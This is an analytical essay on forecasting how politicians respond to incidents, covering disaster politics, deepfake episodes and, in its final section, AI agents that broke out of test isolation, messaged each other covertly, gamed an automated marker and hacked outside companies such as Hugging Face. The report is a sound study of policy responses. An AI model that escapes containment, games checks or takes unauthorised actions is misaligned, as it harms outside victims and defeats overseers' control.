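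*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard and colleagues, 2019) gave 954 Danish politicians simple figures on how satisfied people were with two providers of a public service, and asked which had done better. When one provider was labelled public and the other private, politicians more often got the answer wrong if the correct answer clashed with their views on privatisation. Prior attitudes had even more influence when the politicians received more evidence, although the researchers had expected extra evidence to help.

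Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, then tried the common remedy of making people justify their answers. Politicians who had to do this relied more on their attitudes and less on the figures, and they resisted correction more than ordinary citizens did, possibly because politicians get plenty of practice at defending positions. These were small exercises in one country, and a politician reading a table about schools has less reason to take care than a minister reading a report on a death. Still, a forecaster should not assume that a longer report will bring a hostile minister closer to its conclusion.

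Voters can move apart as well. *Experience, Narratives, and Climate Change Beliefs* (Djourelova, Durante and colleagues, 2024) linked American natural disasters to large election surveys. The same disaster made liberals more concerned about climate change and conservatives less concerned, widening the gap between them by 11 to 17%. Different starting estimates alone can't explain this, because two people who agree about what a disaster is evidence for should move in the same direction. The paper also found that liberal and conservative media told conflicting stories about climate change after disasters. Before predicting how a leader will react to an AI incident, it therefore helps to check which outlets and advisers will explain it to her.

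### How quickly a lesson fades

Flood insurance shows unusually clearly how long a lesson lasts, because American homeowners decide every year whether to buy it, and a flood leaves the price almost unchanged. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) followed insurance policies across the country for 18 years. After a large flood, the share of homeowners with insurance in the affected communities rose by up to 9%, then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

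Most American communities have decades of flood records, so homeowners should have learned very little from one more flood. Yet insurance take-up rose in flooded communities, and it rose a third as much in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, where homeowners could see the flood on the local news. The rise in these dry communities was just as large when the flooded community had a very different history of floods, which made it a poor guide to the viewers' own risk.

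The jump therefore looks like overlearning, but many economists think too few Americans insure against floods in the first place. If they are right, people made a sensible purchase for a poor reason, and dropping the insurance later was the costlier mistake. Gallagher suggests that multi-year contracts could keep people insured, though some homeowners may have bought more cover than they needed.

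Some residents may have forgotten the flood, and others may have moved away. Gallagher could not completely separate the two explanations, but the effect faded faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers mattered. Government departments can also lose a lesson through turnover, even if nobody in them forgets it. If a fifth of the officials who handled an AI incident leave every year, only a third will still be there after five years, and about one in eight after nine.

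### What voters reward

A leader may remember an incident well and still choose the response that voters will notice. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results, county by county, from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster. On average they did not respond to spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

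Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular person, while preparedness protects everybody a little. Nobody sees the damage that a levee prevented, and another president may be in office by the time it is needed. The same reasoning applies to AI. A minister who compensates the victims of a faulty benefits system can meet them on camera, but if she pays for tests that stop the next faulty system, she can't identify the people they protected.

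Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not care about prevention. In two large surveys, most Americans wanted more spending on it, even at the expense of relief or lower taxes, and preferred candidates who pursued it. Ballot measures to fund prevention were also as likely to pass as other ballot measures. Voters could favor prevention and still seem not to care about it if they seldom hear that a politician has paid for it.

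A leader's behaviour depends on what she thinks voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A leader with that belief will tend to announce compensation or a helpline first. She is more likely to fund prevention if her seat is safe or if she can visibly take credit for it.

### Policy windows

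Large policy changes usually need more than an alarmed leader. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that they happen when three things coincide: people are paying attention to a problem, a proposal is ready, and the politics are favourable. The short period when all three are present is a *policy window*. It closes if attention moves elsewhere, key people leave office, or politicians do just enough to feel they have dealt with the problem.

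A larger disaster does not always lead to more legislation. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010 released almost twenty times as much oil but, as Gagliarducci and colleagues note, it led to no significant environmental legislation. The House passed a bill that summer, but the Senate never voted on it.

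Leaders can also miss the chance to act on an incident because the legislature is not in session. Texas holds a regular legislative session only every second year, and the 2022 shooting at a primary school in Uvalde happened between sessions. Nearly a year later, two Republicans joined Democrats in a committee vote to raise the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles, but the bill died soon afterwards.

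Because a policy window opens suddenly and soon closes, politicians tend to use whatever proposal is ready, even if it has little to do with the cause of the incident. The Republican whom Chen and Kappelman interviewed complained that Democrats had passed bills after the shooting that would have done nothing to prevent it. That is a partisan's view, but the risk is general. To predict the law that will follow an AI incident, a forecaster should read the bills introduced in the previous two years as well as the report on what went wrong. If no existing bill deals with the cause, the first law probably won't either.

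### Predicting direction, strength and duration

Suppose an AI system at a hospital chain in one state gives 30 patients the wrong dose of a drug, and some of them die. A senator from that state chairs the health committee. The year before, she sponsored a bill requiring hospitals to tell patients when they use AI. An adviser wants to predict what she will do.

1. Start with her record. Her votes, bills and speeches from before the incident are better evidence than anything she says in the week after it. The default prediction is that she will call the deaths proof that patients need to be told about AI, although telling them would not have corrected a single dose. Predict a reversal only for a specific reason, such as an ally who has already switched or a subject on which she had no settled view.

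2. Adjust for how close the incident was and how free she is to act. Deaths in her own state should make her more active, and more so if she knew a victim or managed the crisis herself. The hurricane studies suggest keeping the adjustment modest. Increase it if she has a safe seat and a sympathetic record. Reduce it if her party's leaders or large donors are opposed.

3. Estimate the chance of a new law separately. Suppose there is an 80% chance that her committee takes up the subject while people still care about it. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it agrees on a bill in time, and the bill would then have a 40% chance of passing. The chance of a law is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%, even if the senator is certain to want one. A finished draft with supporters in both parties could raise the second and third figures a great deal.

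4. Give separate forecasts for attention, belief and policy. Public attention may last only weeks or months. The senator's own interest could last for years, especially if she met the families, but it will leave the committee when she does. An executive order is vulnerable at the next change of president, whereas a law stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Enforcement can still fade if the money for inspectors needs a new vote every year.

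## Forecasting the lessons of deepfake episodes

Politicians are more likely to experience a deepfake first-hand than any other kind of AI incident, because they are often the targets. Joe Biden saw fakes of himself. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, reported sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. If Jervis is right that leaders learn more from first-hand experience, these incidents should teach them more than incidents they only read about. Yet Congress has passed a law against sexual deepfakes almost unanimously and passed nothing on election deepfakes, which caused more public alarm.

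### The recording in Slovakia

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be talking to the journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the vote. The conversation never happened, and both immediately said so. The International Press Institute describes the audio as poor and unconvincing, though subtitles made the words easy to follow. Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election.

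A week later, *The Times* of London asked in a headline whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes". By 21 November, The Dial had published *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), whose subtitle states that a digitally altered video "swung a recent national election". The best-known reply is *Beyond the deepfake hype* by De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. It quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who predicted in January 2024 that the same thing would soon happen in many more countries.

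The claim was attractive because Šimečka had seemed to be ahead and then lost. But part of that lead came from exit polls, which ask people how they have just voted. Anyone the recording had turned against Šimečka would already have voted against him, so a late change of mind can't explain why the exit polls differed from the count. The polls were wrong, and De Nadal and Jančárik think this was because distrustful Fico supporters had refused to talk to pollsters. The head of one polling company admitted a mistake.

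The margin is another difficulty. Fico's party beat Šimečka's by about 148,000 votes, or five percentage points, while *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) puts the recording's audience in the tens of thousands. Even if the recording persuaded 50,000 people to switch from Šimečka to Fico, which would be very surprising for a bad forgery, Fico would still have come first by 48,000 votes without it. But a smaller shift could have changed which coalitions were possible, and nobody knows how many people heard the recording through private messages and chain emails.

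De Nadal and Jančárik give more weight to years of pro-Kremlin campaigning, fatigue with the war in Ukraine and a collapse of trust. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Many of the people most willing to believe the recording therefore learned little new from it. De Nadal and Jančárik don't measure the recording's effect, and they also warn against dismissing deepfakes. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the recording played a key role by bringing disenchanted voters to the polls, but describes its analysis as speculative. The recording may have helped Fico, but the evidence that it decided the election is very weak.

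A leader who believes it did will probably want new rules for AI tools, and may overlook two other factors. Slovak law forbids the media to discuss the election in the last two days before the vote, which made it harder for journalists to debunk the forgery. Prominent people also shared it, including Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court with more than 10,000 followers on the messaging app Telegram. A country with a similar silence period could exempt corrections from it, which would help against forgeries of every kind.

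### The robocall in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, an automated call in what sounded like Biden's voice urged thousands of New Hampshire voters to skip the state's Democratic primary two days later. ASIS International's *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI-Generated Voices*, citing the state attorney general, quotes the call as saying "your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". Biden won the primary easily. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who hired him, said he had meant the call as a warning about the dangers of AI.

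Twelve days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks and broadcasters, adopted a ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). It published the text on 8 February. The agency could move quickly because it had been studying AI and robocalls since November and did not need a new law. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains that a 1991 act already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The commissioners only had to confirm that an AI-generated voice is artificial.

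The FCC (2024) announced the ruling under the headline "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". The ruling doesn't go that far, according to the legal commentary site JD Supra. McDermott Will & Emery's *FCC Requires Consent for AI-Generated Cloned Voice Calls* explains that companies can still use AI voices if the person they call has consented beforehand. Kramer's call was a fixed recording, so the word "prerecorded" arguably covered it before the ruling. The ruling matters more for software that talks to people live, and for state prosecutors pursuing scammers who clone voices.

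This was a sensible response to one phone call, and hard to call overlearning. But it shows how much an institution's powers determine the lesson it draws. The FCC regulates phone calls, so it clarified a rule about them. The ruling would not cover the same fake voice in a social media video, and a legislator who read only the headline might think the problem of AI voices was solved.

The criminal case against Kramer failed for a reason unrelated to AI. The FCC fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges. He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, so the state's voter suppression law did not apply. Legislators who want to deter similar conduct may achieve more by fixing that law than by adding another rule about synthetic voices.

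### The flood that did not come in 2024

Countries with about half of the world's population were due to hold elections in 2024, and after the deepfakes in Slovakia and New Hampshire, many people expected the technology to do serious harm. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says that the American presidential race was supposed to be the "first AI election".

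Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) compares those fears with what happened. The two Princeton computer scientists examined all 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections that *WIRED* had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. They estimated that hiring a video editor or voice actor to make something similar would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the other 39 cases. They also cite a list of false claims about the American election in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one.

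Kapoor and Narayanan wonder whether the database has gaps, because 78 is so few. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which covers a longer period, has 133 entries. Neither count measures how many people a fake fooled, and a forgery can do harm even if an actor could have made it for $300. The review is good evidence that AI played a small part in the falsehoods of 2024, but it can't show what effect any single fake had.

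A year without a convincing case should still reassure officials somewhat. Suppose a senator began 2024 believing there was a 50% chance that deepfakes could decide a close national election. She expected a 60% chance of seeing a convincing case that year if they could, and a 10% chance of seeing one that merely looked convincing if they couldn't. After a year with no such case, her estimate should fall to about 31%. If she concludes that the whole danger was hype, she has overlearned from the absence of an incident.

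She should also ask why 2024 was quiet. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that campaign staff had feared a public backlash if they used AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) similarly found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to limit the legal and reputational consequences. If fear of a backlash was holding campaigns back, 2024 was closer to a near miss than to proof of safety, because the calm could end as soon as a few large campaigns decided that voters would not punish them.

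It is harder to say whether the quiet 2024 elections made officials complacent. Congress did not regulate election deepfakes before the 2026 campaign, which fits the idea. But bills on the subject had already stalled in 2024, when alarm was at its height, so the quiet year can't be the main reason. Courts were another obstacle to regulation, as when a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes in August 2025 for violating free speech. And 26 states did have laws on political deepfakes by the end of 2025, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. Nobody seems to have compared what the same officials said and did before and after the 2024 elections, which would be necessary to show complacency.

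### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect better tools to change much, because the difficult part of spreading a falsehood is reaching people, and AI doesn't make that easier. This argument is strong for an anonymous forger but weaker for a campaign with an advertising budget, which already pays to reach people and can use AI-generated material in its ads.

Campaigns ran AI-generated ads on a large scale in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of these ads in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated it in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the project's October figures. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026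 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the post-election total from the fact-checking organisation Poynter.

| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads with no AI disclaimer | Ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | not given | not given |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | more than 70% | 81% |
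| After the election | not given | $187 million | not given | 90% |

For the 2024 campaigns, the Wesleyan researchers had found less than $50,000. They may have missed more that year, but better searching can't explain a more than 3,000-fold increase. The figures don't measure deception, however, because they include ads in which AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake and leave out ads in which nobody noticed the AI.

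Some of the ads were plainly deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran one showing a fake James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Texas has banned deceptive election deepfakes since 2019, but only in the 30 days before a vote, as Tuquero (2026) notes in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*. Several of the ads against Talarico ran months earlier. The law also covers only state races, according to Common Dreams, and attempts to widen it failed in the legislature. Lawmakers had prepared for a last-minute forgery like the one in Slovakia, and the law was little use against a long advertising campaign.

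Disclosure helps less than the percentages suggest. An earlier Republican ad, in which a realistic deepfake of Talarico read out his old social media posts, had a faint "AI generated" label in one corner. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, told KEYT that he did not notice the label when he first watched the video. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims can influence even voters who recognise that an ad is AI-generated.

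Nobody has yet measured the ads' effect on the results. Democrats had mostly avoided making them. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) reports that the party hoped to use the ads as proof that Republicans could not be trusted. Democrats then won the midterms, but the president's party usually loses ground in midterms whatever ads it runs. Strategists in both parties will be tempted to conclude from the win that the ads failed, which would be outcome bias. The research conflicts. FiftyPlusOne sees growing evidence that AI campaign ads backfire, while KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah university study that found deepfakes as persuasive as genuine videos. Both could be right if voters dislike a campaign for using AI but still absorb what the fake candidate seemed to say.

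### Why sexual deepfakes led to laws

Most deepfakes have had little to do with elections. In 2019 the Amsterdam company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. The case that prompted Congress to act began in October 2023, when a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, made fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat. Her family tried for months to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, but succeeded only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, intervened.

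Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Donald Trump signed it in May 2025. In March, he had told Congress that he would use the bill himself, claiming that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

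Biden and Talarico, whom millions of people could name, were identifiable victims of election deepfakes, so having an identifiable victim can't by itself explain why the law passed. A schoolgirl also gets more sympathy than a politician, and no party gains votes from humiliating her, whereas a fake Talarico is useful to his opponents. Legislators could also build on existing laws against "revenge porn", and courts protect political speech much more strongly than nonconsensual sexual images. All of these factors favor laws against sexual deepfakes, so comparing the two cases can't show how much each one mattered. For a forecaster, the most useful question is probably whether anyone in the legislature benefits from the practice.

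The Take It Down Act soon proved too narrow. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The act punishes people who publish images and requires platforms to remove them on request, but it does not stop a company from offering a tool that makes them. The removal requirement did not take effect until May 2026. Because the act covers only nudity and sexual acts, it probably did not apply to many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis.

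Governments mostly reached for measures they already had. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British government said it would bring into force a law, passed the previous June, that made creating such images an offence. It also continued with a ban on "nudification" apps that it had announced before the dispute. That ban could miss a general chatbot like Grok if it covered only apps built solely for that purpose. In Washington, the Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims sue, as it had in 2024, when the bill died in the House. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the bill's leading supporters in the House, had come across a sexual deepfake of herself.

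The removal duty may also turn out to be too broad. Digital-rights groups warned that platforms with 48 hours to decide would take down lawful pictures to be safe, and that people could abuse the process to silence critics. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims and had long wanted the act's criminal offence, objected to the removal duty.

### What to expect after the next deepfake

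Suppose a fake recording of a candidate spreads three days before the 2028 presidential election, and the candidate narrowly loses. The losing side will almost certainly say that the fake decided the result, and much of the press will repeat the claim within a week. Judging by past cases, the claim will probably be wrong or impossible to prove. It is more plausible if the margin is a few thousand votes and the recording reached many undecided voters.

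Some of the lessons will be too broad. Legislators who think any AI content can swing an election may demand a label on all of it. A synthetic handshake would then get the same warning as an invented confession, and viewers would learn to ignore both. Politicians will also find it easier to dismiss real recordings as fakes, as Trump tried to do with the pictures from Minab. Voters can also draw too broad a lesson and decide, in Ridout's words, "I'm not going to believe anything".

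Actual laws are more likely to be too narrow, because each will be written for the kind of incident that came just before it. Before the midterms, Democrats said they wanted to require disclosure in campaign ads if they retook Congress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Such a rule would cover ads like those of 2026 but not an anonymous recording on Telegram. The president, whose party ran most of those ads, would also have to sign it. There is perhaps a 10% chance that Congress enacts one before the 2028 election. New measures against sexual deepfakes are several times as likely, and they will probably target the people who share images before the companies whose systems make them.

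Better evidence could change these forecasts, and some of it would be cheap to collect. New Hampshire's public records show who voted, so researchers with the list of numbers that Kramer's system dialled could compare turnout among the people on it with turnout among similar voters who got no call. Clearly lower turnout among those on the list would justify much more alarm about the next such recording. A party could also test campaign ads by showing AI versions in some randomly chosen areas and ordinary versions in others, then comparing the votes. If the AI versions won more votes, campaigns in both parties would probably use them in 2028, and a federal disclosure law would become even less likely.

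## Forecasting the lessons of AI agents' break-ins and mishaps

Politicians learn about break-ins by AI agents mostly from the companies that make the agents, often weeks or months afterwards. Between November 2025 and early July 2026, officials in Washington paid little attention to several serious cases. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked another company. Over the next ten weeks, dozens of legislators wrote to OpenAI, Alabama issued a subpoena and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing.

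### The cases that Washington passed over

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to do 80 to 90% of the work in several successful intrusions. The story made front pages. But according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on why officials notice some AI incidents and ignore others, the biggest response in Washington was one sleepy hearing. The title of the official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, suggests that the members also had quantum and cloud computing to discuss.

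Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. In a related attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Claude identified the control systems as a valuable target, although the attackers had not shown interest in them before. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the attempt to get into those systems failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

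In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and published its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Deep in the 244-page document, Anthropic disclosed that the model had broken out of a closed test environment and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. The disclosure drew little comment, although Digital Spirits describes the incident as closely resembling what OpenAI's agents did three months later.

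Mythos did alarm national security officials and financial regulators for another reason, its skill at finding security flaws, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (Axios, 2026) describes private briefings for congressional staff that month. In early June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government test their most advanced models for up to a month before release. He had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday.

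So officials had already learned that AI could help people hack, but they had learned much less about agents that attack targets nobody gave them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder, which it suspected was an autonomous AI agent, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing how well several models could hack, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products. The tests ran on computers that should have had no internet connection.

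OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents did real but limited damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained login credentials. They also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. Tampering with these would have been much worse, because other companies build on them.

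METR found that many of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated marker worked. These agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had quickly worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed that the marker would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Both companies had at first thought the agents were looking for the answers to their test.

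OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. In one, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Meta reported a similar case in August. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own, and *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

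This apparently sudden wave came partly from companies looking harder, and some of the break-ins were months old. Anthropic's fourth case dated from January, but nobody at the company noticed it until August.

### Why officials noticed this one

| Incident | Who publicised it | How far people directed the AI | Known harm | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese spying campaign | Anthropic, prominently | People chose the targets; AI did 80–90% of the work | Several successful intrusions | Part of one House hearing |
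| Mexican agencies | Little-known security firms | A person ran the attack; AI did about 75% of the work | Hundreds of millions of records stolen | Almost none |
| Mythos Preview's escape | Anthropic, deep in a long document | Nobody asked for the public posts | None reported | Almost none to the escape itself |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nobody directed the attack | Some private data and credentials taken | Letters, bills and a hearing |

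The amount of harm can't explain the difference, since the theft in Mexico was far larger. Digital Spirits points out that OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw, which takes unusual skill. That skill is another kind of severity and might explain the difference, but it probably wasn't what most alarmed the politicians who wrote to OpenAI. They complained mainly about the company's weak controls and its failure to notice the attack.

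An AI system that escapes and attacks by itself makes a better story than a spy with a new tool. Yet few people heard about Mythos Preview's escape, which was the same kind of story. Digital Spirits suggests that the source probably matters about as much as the story, and the events of July offer a rough test. On 16 July, Hugging Face described an attack by a suspected AI agent. Its announcement seems to have drawn no official response comparable to the one that came after OpenAI, a famous company, took responsibility for the attack. The harm was the same, but two days after OpenAI's admission, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill citing the break-in.

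A famous source is not enough either, because Anthropic itself had announced the Chinese campaign. But the obvious culprit in that case was a foreign government, whereas after the July break-in officials could blame an American company and demand its documents.

Earlier alarms probably helped too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that American regulators had already had several "wake-up moments", including Mythos. But if the buildup of alarms were the main reason, Anthropic's later disclosures should have drawn a bigger reaction than OpenAI's, and they drew a smaller one. Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* reports 29 signatures on a letter to OpenAI and 22 on a similar letter to Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's cases were milder and the company had found them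 itself.

The Hugging Face case was the first of these to combine an AI system acting on its own, an outside victim and a prominent admission by an American company. We can't tell from one case which of these factors mattered most. A forecaster should expect a strong reaction when all three are present, and be much less confident of one when any is missing, even if the harm is greater.

### Poor isolation or reckless agents

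The investigations support two lessons that lead to different policies. One is that companies need to isolate their tests better. The other is that training has produced agents that recklessly pursue high scores and may do so wherever they can.

The evidence for poor isolation is strong. OpenAI's test computers had a route to the internet, and the company did not run its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos thinks well-known security practices still decide how such cases end. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he describes the break-in as more a failure of containment than a story about a new kind of attacker.

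OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious this was. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts this failure in its headline. Better isolation would not fix the failure to act on warnings, because the next weakness will also produce early signs that somebody has to act on.

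The evidence for recklessness comes partly from the agents' written reasoning. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded them. Unauthorised messages between agents had become more common too. METR could not check this explanation because OpenAI had excluded the earlier training incidents from METR's review. But OpenAI had little reason to invent a fault in its training, since that is harder to repair than a network.

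Anthropic changed its diagnosis within six weeks. In July it called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' values, because it had told Claude that the tests were simulations without internet access, and Claude appeared to believe it. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded instead that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers replayed one case and made it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training, so the evidence linking training to recklessness is weaker here than at OpenAI.

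Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. That is compatible with its new diagnosis, because isolation can block an agent's harmful actions without changing its tendency to attempt them. The two lessons give different predictions when an agent is meant to have access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. Better isolation would not have solved the problem in that test, and it won't solve it for a business that gives an agent access to its email and bank accounts.

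These were all hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence about an agent that books flights. OpenAI found that its public product's instructions and controls could cut the rate of attacks on computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but the remaining risk depends on how much people use the agents. If an agent without those protections attacked something in one of every 100 difficult tasks, a hundredfold reduction would lower the rate to one in 10,000. A company that ran a million such tasks would still have about 100 attacks.

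Officials could hear very different estimates of how often Claude does this. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In a later reconstruction of the conditions behind the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The search included many runs that may have given Claude no reason to look outside the test, while the reconstruction covered only conditions that did. Since the low rate reflects how rare those conditions were in the past, the reconstruction is the better guide to what happens when they recur.

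OpenAI's agents also behaved worst on tasks that the company's models had never solved. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, might therefore prevent a lot of trouble with little effort. But customers will set impossible tasks by accident, so agents will still need to learn when to stop.

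### What officials concluded

Officials learned the lesson about isolation first. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing and question how rigorously it secured and monitored its tests (House Homeland Security Democrats, 2026). Three days later, 15 Republican state attorneys general sent a harsher letter, demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and stop prompting models to carry out advanced hacking in internal tests until it could do so safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

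The attorneys general's demand would have stopped the tests that led to the break-in. But the agents had first left messages for one another in May, during training, so halting the tests alone would not have stopped the behaviour from developing. It would also have made it harder to find out how well new models can hack before their release. The attorneys general wrote that the agents broke in to steal an answer key, which was the best explanation available at the time. METR published a different account three weeks later.

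House Democrats asked better questions about the cause. In a letter of 10 August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed 23 questions, including what scoring incentives OpenAI had given the agents and whether the company had seen the agents cheat before. But after OpenAI replied, Casar (2026) criticised its "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", again emphasising isolation.

The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill of 23 July, would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, cites the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to argue for the bill. A shutdown rule would help if a company could not stop its agents. But OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day it detected the attack on its own computers, about a week after the worst of the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI mainly needed to notice sooner and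 to decide in advance who could halt a test.

Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, took the break-in as proof of the need for mandatory independent audits, "such as would be required in my Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act". A forecaster who knew his record would have expected this. Such audits are also one of the better remedies, because auditors can look for either cause if the law gives them access to training as well as to tests.

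The Republican attorneys general are harder to explain by party positions alone. The Trump administration took office wanting as little AI regulation as possible, yet these attorneys general threatened action against a leading American developer. One of them was Ken Paxton, whose Senate campaign ran the deepfake of James Talarico. He evidently saw no contradiction, which suggests that a politician can be alarmed by one use of AI and not by another.

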